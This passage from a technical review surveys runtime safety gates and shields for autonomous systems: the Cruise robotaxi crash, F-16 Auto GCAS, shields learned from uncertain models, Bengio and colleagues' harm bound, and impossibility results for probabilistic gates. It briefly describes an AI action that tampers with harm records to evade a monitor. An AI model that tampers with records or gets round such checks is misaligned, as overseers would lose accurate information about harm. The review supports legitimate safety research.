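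Aircraft also face several dangers at once. A pull-up may avoid the ground, and a turn may avoid another aircraft, but there may be no manoeuvre that avoids both. A state can therefore belong to the safe sets of two separate fallbacks and still be unrecoverable. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, an experimental design, gives each danger its own monitor and recovery and deals with the most critical one first. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it might cross a geofence, the boundary of its permitted flight area, while pulling up to avoid the ground. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs much more and takes longer to build.

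### The Cruise crash

Cars can stop, but their fallbacks can fail too, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found, in a report commissioned and published by Cruise (2024), that the taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet before its final stop.

The dragging happened during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), sent to the US road-safety regulator, explains that its cars had two main responses to a collision. They would stop and stay in place or, in many cases, pull over out of traffic. The software chose based on factors such as the point of impact, the other road users involved and the apparent severity. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and instructed the car to pull over.

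Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the sequence from Quinn Emanuel's report and an engineering study by the consultancy Exponent. The taxi braked to a stop 1.78 seconds after hitting the pedestrian and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. It reached 7.7 mph before its software detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped it. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

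If the taxi had stopped and stayed put, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, so the taxi was outside that maneuver's safe set, where even a tested recovery routine does not help. The software had misjudged the taxi's state, so premise 3 failed as well as premise 4.

A black-box gate might not have prevented this. Mehmood and colleagues themselves suggest steering to the side of the road and stopping as a safe command sequence for a car. If the gate's model did not include the person under the car, the gate could have simulated the pull-over, found nothing wrong and approved it.

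Such a manoeuvre aims for a state that the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that, despite the name, this means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest level possible. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving, even though stopped robotaxis had already drawn criticism for blocking traffic.

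Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that would have kept the taxi stationary in this crash. The company estimated that its collision software could cause a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles of test driving would most likely include no such crash. Ordinary testing will rarely reveal the states in which a fallback is dangerous, so designers have to identify them by analysis.

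### The F-16 ground-collision system

The best evidence that a simple fallback can work comes from the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which rescued the unconscious student pilot over Arizona. Its only recovery manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at about five times the force of gravity. The system's computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow in this manoeuvre and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system takes over.

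The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service, according to Tal Galaor, who heads the Israeli arm of the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported his count on 2 December 2026, along with his statement that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin's undated web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same totals and dates the US Air Force's first use of the system to late 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the count.

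These counts of successes come from the manufacturer and the press, and they omit crashes the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of accidents in which a pilot flies an F-16 into the ground. Such accidents account for three quarters of F-16 fatalities.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than many gates. It only has to prevent collisions with the ground, which doesn't move, and engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly. The recovery also doesn't have to leave the aircraft safe forever. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the terrain, and it can step in again if the pilot flies back towards the ground. In the Arizona case, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder on the controls.

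The designers also had to make sure that the fallback itself did no damage. They ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order, surprising for a collision-avoidance system, was critical to its acceptance. An automatic pull-up during aerial refuelling or landing could cause an accident, so the system must not activate then. It also must not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

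To avoid unnecessary interventions, the designers studied when pilots would pull up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that the system should wait until the aircraft is within 1.5 seconds of the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. One pilot said a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

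Auto GCAS is not a strictly sound gate, because it doesn't activate when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow. It warns the pilot when the speed is too low for a recovery, but it doesn't stop the pilot from slowing down that far. To satisfy premise 4, it would have to block any command that takes the aircraft into a state where the pull-up isn't available. It would then have to block landings, which is why pilots can switch it off and why its designers put avoiding interference ahead of preventing collisions.

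## Errors in the world model and in the gate's view of the state

A gate can calculate correctly and still let a car crash if its world model (premise 2) or its estimate of the present state (premise 3) is wrong. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is on a wet road, where it can brake at only 3.5 m/s², but the gate's world model still uses 5 m/s². As before, the gate lets the car hold its speed of 20 m/s at 70 m from the wall and applies full braking at 50 m. On this road, the car needs 20²/(2 × 3.5), or about 57 m, to stop. It hits the wall at about 7 m/s, even though every action passed the check or came from the fallback.

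A gate built for the wet road would have braked at 70 m, and the car would have stopped about 13 m short of the wall. On a dry road, the same gate also brakes at 70 m, and the car stops 30 m short. At 20 m/s, the dry-road gate lets the car hold speed if it is at least 60 m away, while the wet-road gate requires about 77 m, so on a dry road every refusal by the wet-road gate between those two distances is unnecessary.

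Engineers can cover both roads with one model by treating the braking strength as part of the disturbance w, with bounds of 3.5 and 5 m/s². The gate must find an action that is safe for every w, so its check becomes the wet-road check. Wider bounds make premise 2 more likely to be true, but the gate also refuses more actions that would have been safe.

### Offline proofs need a model too

If an offline proof that a neural network always brakes in time assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car driven by that network could still hit the wall on the wet road, as the gated car did. The objection therefore applies to both methods, though not in quite the same way.

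A gate can use the measured state. If a headwind has slowed the car, the next check starts from the lower speed, whereas an offline proof has to cover every speed that any wind could have produced. A gate in the region-based design also predicts only one step before it measures again, so small prediction errors have little time to build up. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also favour runtime checks, because a machine-learning system has too many possible inputs to check in advance and they expect the safety of one particular answer to be easier to check.

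These advantages did not help the car on the wet road. The gate correctly predicted that 50 m would remain after one step, but engineers had calculated the safe set offline using the wrong braking strength. By the time a speed measurement could have revealed the error, the car was already braking as hard as it could. A one-step prediction is enough only if the safe set correctly accounts for the whole recovery.

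Engineers verifying a policy offline can spend weeks on a proof, repeat it with several models and ask outsiders to look for missing assumptions. A runtime gate has to finish its check before the control deadline, which pushes designers towards simpler models. They can get some of the benefits of both approaches by computing a cautious safe set offline and leaving only a quick comparison for runtime, but they then have to choose how cautious to be before they know which road the car will be on.

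### A shield learned from samples

Engineers often don't know the right bounds and have to estimate them from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a shield for this situation. Their world model is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. They assume these probabilities are unknown but a simulator can produce samples.

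Hamel-De le Court and colleagues put an interval around each observed frequency rather than taking the simplest approach of treating it as the true probability. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95 per cent confidence, every one contains its true probability. They then build the shield as if an adversary picked the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

Suppose the specification allows a 5 per cent chance of ever crashing. An action leads either to a good state, from which the best behaviour still crashes 1 per cent of the time, or to a bad state, from which it crashes 20 per cent of the time. Based on the data, the chance of reaching the bad state is between 10 and 30 per cent. A robust shield uses the worst case, in which the chance of a crash is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20, or 6.7 per cent, so it blocks the action. A shield that used a single estimate of 20 per cent would calculate a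 4.8 per cent chance of a crash and allow the action. The robust shield would allow it too if more samples narrowed the range to 15–20 per cent.

The shield also tracks how much of the 5 per cent remains. It divides what is left among the possible next states so that, even with the worst probabilities, the average never exceeds the amount it started with. One theorem states that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, any policy that obeys the shield meets the specification in the real process. A second theorem bounds the reward lost compared with the best safe policy, and the bound tightens as the intervals narrow.

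The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with from 10 to 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. Shields based on single estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met that level wherever the researchers could build them. With too few samples in one Pac-Man version, the intervals were so wide that no shield could satisfy the specification. With somewhat more samples, the shields were safe but earned less, and with many samples they performed close to a shield built from the true probabilities. Each safety rate was measured over only 15 episodes for each of three random seeds, so the theorem is stronger evidence for the robust shields than the tests are.

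The theorem has a gap that more data can't close. If an action has never caused a crash in 20,000 samples, a 95 per cent interval for that one outcome still allows a crash probability of about 1 in 5,400. To rule out an outcome that has never occurred, engineers must either know in advance which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has some minimum probability. The samples also have to come from the process the shield will run on. If a team took all its samples on dry roads, it would get narrow intervals around a braking strength that is wrong for wet ones.

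### Learning the model while the gate is running

Sampling every action in every state is harmless in a simulator, but a simulator is itself a world model. On a real machine, it would mean trying dangerous actions. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate how likely each next state is from the learner's own experience. They assume that engineers know only which next states are possible. By default, they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

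Uncertainty about an action's risk creates a conflict between caution and learning. Say the data put the risk between 10 and 30 per cent, and the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows it. If the true risk is 12 per cent, the robust shield is wrong, but the learner never takes the action and so never collects the data that would correct the error. Brorholt and colleagues saw this happen when they let the learner explore only actions the shield allowed. After the shield had found one acceptable route, the learner eventually stopped trying new actions, and it missed better routes in two of the five environments.

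Their solution is to ignore the shield at 5 per cent of training steps and pick a random action from the full list. Some actions therefore reach the environment unchecked, so premise 1 does not hold while the model is being learned. In most of the environments, there were still about as many violations during training as with a shield that used the true probabilities.

Under the default settings, the finished policies were unsafe in between 0 and 8.3 per cent of episodes. The highest rate was in an aircraft-avoidance task, although the shield was meant to keep the risk below 5 per cent. When no action met that limit, the shield allowed any action within one percentage point of the safest, and in the aircraft task it used this fallback most of the time. The robust reading of the data also did not always produce the safest policy. In the aircraft task, the learner found a mediocre route early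 and gathered a lot of data about it. Less familiar routes had wider intervals and so looked riskier, which led the robust shield to keep the learner on the mediocre route.

The default estimator has no statistical guarantee. An alternative with a guarantee needed more data and in some cases never became precise enough for the shield to work as intended.

The experiments also show how much a gate with a short lookahead can miss. In the crossroads environment, the learner chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. In the gravity environment, it must collect rewards near a gravity well without falling in. The table gives results for the finished policies.

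| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

A longer look-ahead made the gravity policies safer but removed nearly all their reward. At the crossroads, looking 75 steps ahead gave no more protection than looking 6 ahead. A short horizon therefore helps a gate only when something else, such as a correct safe set, accounts for what happens beyond that horizon.

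### Bounding harm over many candidate models

Intervals describe uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose structure is known. Bengio and colleagues consider the case where exactly one of many complete theories of the world is true, but nobody knows which. The theories all fit the available evidence and give different estimates of the harm an action would cause. Averaging these estimates fails when the true theory is in the minority. If the gate uses the most pessimistic estimate instead, it can't underestimate the true risk.

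Some theories are much more plausible than others, so the gate needs a rule for ignoring the implausible ones. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers that weight according to how well the theory predicts the data. The gate ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least c times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it, where c is a small cut-off. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives.

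Let p be the prior weight of the true theory and q the chance of failure the designer will accept. The main result, Proposition 4.5, is that if c is less than q × p, then with probability at least 1 − q, the gate's figure is at least the true probability of harm at all times and for all actions.

Data that come from the true theory seldom lower its weight much. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's current weight. W doesn't rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows to 1/q times its starting value is at most q. So with probability at least 1 − q, the true theory's weight never falls below q × p, which is more than c. All the weights add up to 1, so any theory whose weight exceeds c passes the test. The true theory therefore stays on the list, and the highest figure on the list is at least as high as the true theory's figure.

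Suppose the gate gives a weight of 0.99 to "the road is dry" and 0.01 to "the road is wet", and the policy proposes to hold speed at a distance of 70 m. A crash is certain under the wet theory and impossible under the dry one. The average risk is 1 per cent, so a gate that averaged the theories and allowed a risk of up to 2 per cent would admit the action. Bengio and colleagues' gate, with q at 5 per cent and c at 0.0004, keeps the wet theory, calculates a risk of 100 per cent and refuses the action.

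Now suppose a brake test gives a result that is 50 times more likely on a dry road than on a wet one. The weight of the theory that the road is wet falls to about 0.0002, so the gate drops that theory and lets the car hold its speed. If the road is wet, the chance that misleading evidence ever causes the gate to drop the theory is at most 5 per cent.

This guarantee requires the true theory to be on the original list. If no theory on the list allows for wet roads, no amount of evidence will add one. Designers must also choose c without knowing p, since they don't know which theory is true. A lower c is safer, but the gate's checks then include more far-fetched theories.

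Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. The payouts depend on a hidden pattern with 1,024 possibilities, all equally likely at the start, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires c to be below about 0.00005. They ran 10,000 episodes for each setting. Cut-offs near 1 led to frequent explosions. At cut-offs in between, the gate did about as well as one that averaged the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. Its advantage over averaging was clearest at cut-offs near zero, where it rejected almost every action, with few explosions and little reward.

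Refusing every action was also harmless in this test because it ended the episode, but a moving car would need a fallback. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions no matter how much data arrives. Two other open problems are how to calculate the weights for realistic sets of theories and how to allow for errors in a neural network that estimates them.

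Data can't settle every disagreement between theories. Bengio and colleagues give the example of two theories that differ only in whether they count the harm that occurs or the harm that the system records. As long as the recording works, both predict the same data, so their relative weights don't change. With a low enough cut-off, the gate keeps both theories and can refuse an action that would tamper with the records.

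### When two states look alike

The same difficulty arises for the present state. Take the car at 20 m/s in fog. If it is 60 m from the wall, it may safely hold speed, because 40 m will remain. If it is 50 m away, it may not. Theorem 2 of Wan and colleagues limits how well any gate can do when its sensors struggle to tell two such states apart. It involves three quantities:

- ᾱ, the gate's risk, is the highest acceptable probability that the gate's set of allowed actions contains a non-viable one when the car is at 50 m.
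- ρ, the refusal rate, is the probability that the gate refuses to let the car hold speed at 60 m, where doing so is safe.
- δ, the distinguishability, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the states always look alike and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

The theorem states that

ᾱ + ρ + δ ≥ 1

The derivation starts with the car at 50 m, where admitting "hold speed" is a failure, so the gate admits it with probability at most ᾱ. Moving the car to 60 m changes the probability of any set of observations by at most δ. The gate's decision depends only on its observations and any random choices of its own, so at 60 m it admits the action with probability at most ᾱ + δ. The probability of admitting the action at 60 m is 1 − ρ by definition, so 1 − ρ ≤ ᾱ + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

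With a risk of 0.01 and a distinguishability of 0.2, the gate has to refuse the good action at least 79 per cent of the time. A single distance reading with normally distributed errors gives this distinguishability if the typical error is about 20 m. With a typical error of 3 m, the distinguishability rises to about 0.9 and the minimum refusal rate falls to about 9 per cent. Further readings can raise the distinguishability if their errors are independent. But if no available measurement differs between the two states, the distinguishability stays at 0 however long the gate takes readings, and the gate must refuse the good action at least 99 per cent of the time.

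Wan and colleagues list three ways to operate safely despite this ambiguity. Engineers can prove offline that the dangerous state never arises, for instance because a barrier makes the car stop earlier. The gate can admit only actions that are viable in both states. In the fog, these include braking at half strength, which leaves the car able to stop from either 50 or 60 m. If no action is viable in both states, the gate can hand control to the fallback. Designers who accept a stated risk can also raise ᾱ so that the gate refuses less often.

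One recommended design confines all the statistical uncertainty to the state estimate. A state estimator calculates a region that contains the true state throughout the run, except with probability Γ. The gate then uses an exact calculation to admit only actions that are viable everywhere in that region. The probability of a violation is at most Γ + η, where η again covers failures of the design-time certificate. Better sensors shrink the region, so the gate can admit more actions under the same bound.

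The region must hold for all the state variables at once. If each of 13 independent variables has its own 95 per cent interval, all 13 contain the true values only about 51 per cent of the time.

The derivation applies to any decision-maker, not only a gate. A policy verified offline that saw the same foggy readings also could not reliably hold speed at 60 m and avoid doing so at 50 m. It could do better only with better information, which it might well have if it were a neural network using camera images while the gate relied on a simple range sensor. An offline proof could use the images, but the engineers would then need a trustworthy model of what the camera shows in every kind of fog.

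### The dispute over open-ended settings

For a car and a wall, engineers at least know which quantities matter. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI, the research agenda that Dalrymple and colleagues formally defined, hope to extend world models to much messier settings, and critics doubt that this can work. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and parts of reality are unknown. Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

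Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification on the landing software. Their proof covered bugs in the program, but it did not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

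Both critics discuss a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for machines that provably can't synthesise dangerous DNA. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would require simulating a whole human body for years. A body has about 36 trillion cells. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes. The data needed to start a whole-body simulation would also be missing. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of one human brain.

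A reply to Dickson's article objects that this attacks a much more ambitious claim than the proposal makes. The machine would only have to be unable to make certain pathogens. Omohundro has explained that a biosafety board could list approved sequences and the machine would reject all others. Such a gate doesn't need a model of the human body. People still have to make the hard biological judgement, but they make it beforehand, when they compile the list, and a new and useful sequence has to wait for their approval.

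Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, argues more generally that a world model doesn't need to be exact, as long as every claim in it is true. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a proof without predicting the temperature. Such a model is called a sound over-approximation because it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. The car model that allows any braking strength from 3.5 to 5 m/s² is one, provided the road is never too slippery for the car to brake at 3.5 m/s².

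Ammann applies this to viruses. To show that a virus can't infect a person, biologists would check whether any of its proteins could get it through the membrane of a human cell. They would only need to model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius rather than a whole body. Ammann accepts that the test would also exclude some useful gene therapies, which trades usefulness for safety just as braking early on a dry road does. But the test only covers infection, and a DNA sequence that codes for a toxin can do harm without infecting anyone.

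Ammann also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The developers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most of the people it was built to play. A rough model can therefore be good enough for a task, but this approximation had no proven limit on its error, so it isn't an example of a sound model. Ammann proposes adding a runtime monitor that switches to a backup when observations differ from the model's predictions.

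The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Ammann considers the approach suitable for areas with well-established science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. The two sides still disagree about whether models of such systems can be broad enough to be true and narrow enough to allow useful actions. Critics want a working demonstration. An argument that a model is sound isn't enough, because a model that allowed anything to happen would also be sound.

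They also differ on how far AI can help. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but doubts that it will do much for modelling before it surpasses human experts. Ammann is more hopeful in the programme's revised thesis, which describes a modelling language for people and AI agents to use together. The language would express both probabilities and "Knightian" uncertainty, where the modeller can give a range of possibilities but no probabilities. Ammann also acknowledges that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

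In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that the leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. Engineers can describe a firewall's software far more completely than a road or a virus. A success would therefore be good evidence that AI can reduce the effort verification takes, but weak evidence that anyone can build a sound model of the physical world.

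## Why a limit on each step may not limit the risk of the whole run

Even a correct world model can contain risks that no action removes. Suppose a car's brakes have a tiny chance of failing in any given second. No behaviour can then guarantee that a moving car will stop before the wall, so a gate that required certainty would block every action. In such cases, engineers write a specification that allows a small probability of violation, such as one in a thousand per run.

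A limit of this kind does not satisfy premise 5 of the argument for gates, which requires a safety property. A single run can show that a crash happened at a definite moment, but not that crashes are too frequent. Their frequency depends on the probabilities of all possible runs, and the gate observes only one of them.

### How small risks add up

The most direct solution is to divide the whole run's risk limit among its steps. If that limit is one in a thousand and the run has a million steps, an equal split allows each step a risk of one in a billion. By the union bound, the total risk is then at most one in a thousand. A million steps is not a long run, since a car that makes one decision a second reaches that number in under 12 days.

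Engineers have to derive a per-step risk of one in a billion from a model because they can't confirm it by testing. For 95 per cent confidence, they would need about three billion steps without a failure, which would take 95 years at one step a second.

A small risk at each step can add up to a large risk over the whole run. If every step carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in a million steps is about 63 per cent. The gate that Bengio and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, because it refuses an action only if that action's own probability of harm is too high. If it allows actions with a 1 per cent risk, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent actions at that level causes harm is also about 63 per cent.

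The sum of the steps' risks is only an upper limit on the risk of the whole run, which can be far lower if failures cluster in the same runs. Suppose a sensor is faulty on one run in a thousand, and the gate fails at every step of that run but never on any other. Each step then has a failure probability of one in a thousand, and so does the whole run. Designers can use the lower figure only if they can show that failures cluster.

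### Gates that ignore past risk

Many gates for random environments apply the same threshold at every step. The following example of a drone flight in three legs uses numbers from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026). On each of the first two legs, the policy can choose a safe route or a shortcut that has a 10 per cent chance of a crash. The last leg has a 10 per cent chance of a crash whatever the policy does. The specification allows a 20 per cent chance of a crash over the whole flight.

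Suppose the gate admits any action that keeps the remaining risk at or below 20 per cent, assuming the safest choices from then on. If the policy proposes the first shortcut, that risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent, so the gate admits it. If the drone survives, the risk for the second shortcut is also 19 per cent, so the gate admits that too. A policy that always takes both shortcuts crashes 27.1 per cent of the time. With ten optional shortcuts instead of two, every check would still give 19 per cent, but the total risk would be about 69 per cent.

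Both calculations are correct, but each treats the flight as if it had just begun. Brorholt and colleagues use a shield that works this way. They keep it memoryless to make it easy to compute, and acknowledge that it therefore ignores risk accumulated before the current state.

Jansen and colleagues introduced a relative threshold in 2020. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines it as a rule that passes an action if the chance of staying safe afterwards is at least λ times the best chance available. With λ at 0.9, both shortcuts pass. Over n steps, the rule guarantees only λⁿ times the best chance. For 100 steps at the same λ, that is less than 0.003 per cent of the best chance. Guaranteeing 99.9 per cent over a million steps would require a λ within about a billionth of 1, which makes the rule as strict as equal shares.

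*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses per-step thresholds that add up to the limit for the whole run. It suggests equal shares for a run of known length, and shrinking thresholds with a finite sum for an endless one. If the first step gets half of a one-in-a-thousand limit and each later step gets half as much as the one before, the threshold falls below one in a billion by the twentieth step.

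Their gate compares each threshold with the total risk that remains if the fallback takes over after the proposed action. Splitting the drone's 20 per cent limit equally gives each leg a threshold of about 6.7 per cent. The last leg alone carries a 10 per cent risk, so the gate rejects every proposal and the fallback flies the safe routes. The flight stays within its limit, but the gate has rejected a shortcut that would also have kept it within the limit.

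### A gate observes only one branch

A gate with a memory could handle the drone properly by admitting one shortcut and refusing the other. Heck and colleagues prove that memory isn't enough in general. They define two guarantees for a gate:

- Strong safety: whatever the policy, the system meets the specification once the gate has corrected the policy's choices.
- Strong permissiveness: if a policy already meets the specification by itself, the gate never changes its choices.

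The gate has considerable advantages. It has access to the exact probabilities in the world model and a record of the whole run so far. It also receives the policy's probability for each action, not just the action chosen.

The proof uses a run that starts with a fair coin toss. Heads sends the system to the left branch and tails to the right. On either branch, the policy chooses between a safe action and a risky action that always causes a violation. The specification allows a violation with probability 0.5.

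A policy that takes the risky action on only one branch, left or right, causes a violation half the time, so it meets the specification. A policy that takes it on both branches always causes a violation.

Suppose a gate is both strongly safe and strongly permissive. Because it is strongly permissive, it must admit the risky action on the left when the left-only policy proposes it. If the coin lands heads, the policy that is risky on both branches has the same history and proposes the same action as the left-only policy, so the gate must admit that action too. If the coin lands tails, the same reasoning applies with the right-only policy. The gate therefore never changes the choices of the policy that is risky on both branches, and the system always ends in a violation. This contradicts strong safety, so no such gate exists.

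Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For a limit of 0.001, one can add another random step before the coin toss. This step causes an immediate violation with probability 0.0005, leads to the coin toss with probability 0.001, and otherwise ends the run safely. The total risk is 0.001 if the policy is risky on one branch and 0.0015 if it is risky on both, so the same problem arises for the gate.

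If the limit is zero, a gate can have both guarantees. Any chance of a violation on the left branch breaks the specification, whatever happens on the right. The gate can therefore block exactly those actions after which no later choices can guarantee avoiding a violation. A policy that meets the specification never takes such an action, so the gate never interferes with it. Heck and colleagues credit this result to Alshiekh and colleagues, whose water-tank shield is an example. The same reasoning covers systems without randomness, such as the car on a dry road, if the model is exact and the state is known.

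### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated gates

Enforcing a probabilistic limit at runtime requires an assumption about what the policy would have done on the branches that didn't happen. Heck and colleagues' optimistic gate assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible there. At each step, the gate calculates how much the policy's choice raises the risk above the lowest achievable level and multiplies that increase by the probability of reaching that step. It adds up the results and allows choices as long as the total stays within the gap between the specification's risk limit and the lowest risk achievable from the start of the run.

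For the drone, the lowest achievable risk is 10 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, which leaves 10 percentage points to spare. The first shortcut uses 9. The second would use 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, for a total of 17.1, so the gate refuses it. In the coin-toss example, however, the risky action uses 0.5 × 1 on either branch, which is exactly the amount to spare, so the gate admits it on both. The optimistic gate is strongly permissive, but its only safety guarantee is that the choices made so far could have come from some policy that meets the specification.

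The pessimistic gate assumes that the policy will act as dangerously as possible on the other branches. It adds up how much safer the policy's choices have been than the most dangerous ones available, and admits a risky choice only if the total risk would stay within the limit under that assumption. The most dangerous drone policy has a 27.1 per cent risk, so the policy must first cut this by 7.1 percentage points. Taking the safe route on the first leg cuts it by 8.1 points, after which the gate admits the second shortcut. The gate refuses the first shortcut, even from a policy that would have flown safely afterwards. In the coin-toss example, it admits only safe actions. This gate is strongly safe but often refuses actions unnecessarily.

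A saturated gate is strongly safe but would lose that guarantee if it allowed any more policies. In the coin-toss example, one saturated gate allows the risky action only on the left and another only on the right. Others split the risk, such as a gate that allows the risky action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right. Saturated gates always exist, but someone has to decide how much risk each branch gets before knowing which policy will use it.

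Heck and colleagues have no general algorithm for computing a saturated gate, but they can approach one using a log of past runs. They start with a gate that admits only the safest actions. They then go through the log and add each recorded choice, paired with its history, if the worst policy that the enlarged gate would allow still meets the limit. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a useful one later.

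Engineers can also extend the gate while the system is in use, but only between runs. If the gate updated during a run of the coin-toss example, it would allow the left risky action whenever the coin landed heads and the right one whenever it landed tails. Every run would then end in a violation, even though each update had passed the check.

### Permissiveness and cost in simulation

The experiments covered a slippery corridor, a power-management task and two drone-delivery tasks, the larger with about 87,000 states. For each task, Heck and colleagues set three limits and tested three policies under each, which made 36 combinations. One policy was greedy and ignored safety, one was timid and one chose at random. In the table, "allowed" is the share of the policy's choices that the gate left unchanged. The zero-risk gate admits only the safest actions.

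| Task, policy and limit | Risk without a gate | Zero-risk gate: allowed | Threshold gate: risk / allowed | Optimistic gate: risk / allowed | Gate built from a log: risk / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy, 1% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 16.5% / 100% | 1.0% / 79.2% |
| Small drone task, greedy, 20% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 24.2% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Large drone task, greedy, 20% | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 58.6% / 96.7% | 20.0% / 74.3% |
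| Corridor, random, 5% | 73.3% | 11.6% | 0.0% / 11.6% | 73.1% / 100% | 5.0% / 14.2% |

The threshold gate exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. With the greedy policy in the large drone task and a 20 per cent limit, it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the log-built gate, but its design did not guarantee this. With the random policy in the corridor, the optimistic gate hardly reduced the risk, because random choices spread the probability over so many histories that the risk along any one of them looks negligible. The pessimistic gate allowed almost exactly as much as the zero-risk gate throughout.

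The gate built from logs stayed within the limit every time, as the theory requires, but it depends on histories that already appear in the logs. A random policy in the small drone task seldom repeats a history, and there the gate allowed 72.2 per cent of choices, the same as the zero-risk gate. A version that considers only the present state allowed 81.2 per cent at the 20 per cent limit. For the greedy policy in the large drone task, that version allowed only 16 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for the version that uses history.

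The gates needed only modest computing resources. Counting the simulator's running time, the zero-risk gate handled 2,200 to 2,900 decisions a second, the log-built gate 1,600 to 2,300, and the gate that updated between runs 700 to 1,800. The last two needed at most about 430 MB of extra memory. Most log-built gates came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data. In the small drone task, however, the updating gate slowed from 2,200 decisions a second on 10-step runs to 300 on 200-step runs. A million-step run would be 5,000 times as long as the longest run tested.

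### Policies that declare their plans

The impossibility proof depends on the gate having no information about what the policy would do on the other branch. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by making the policy output how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. The shield only checks that the average of these shares, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is no more than the risk now available.

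In the coin-toss example, the policy starts with a risk of 0.5 and must declare the risk of each branch before the toss. The left-only policy assigns 1 to the left and 0 to the right, and the right-only policy does the reverse. Both declarations average 0.5, so both policies pass. A policy that is risky on both branches would have to assign 1 to each, and the shield would reject it because the average would exceed 0.5.

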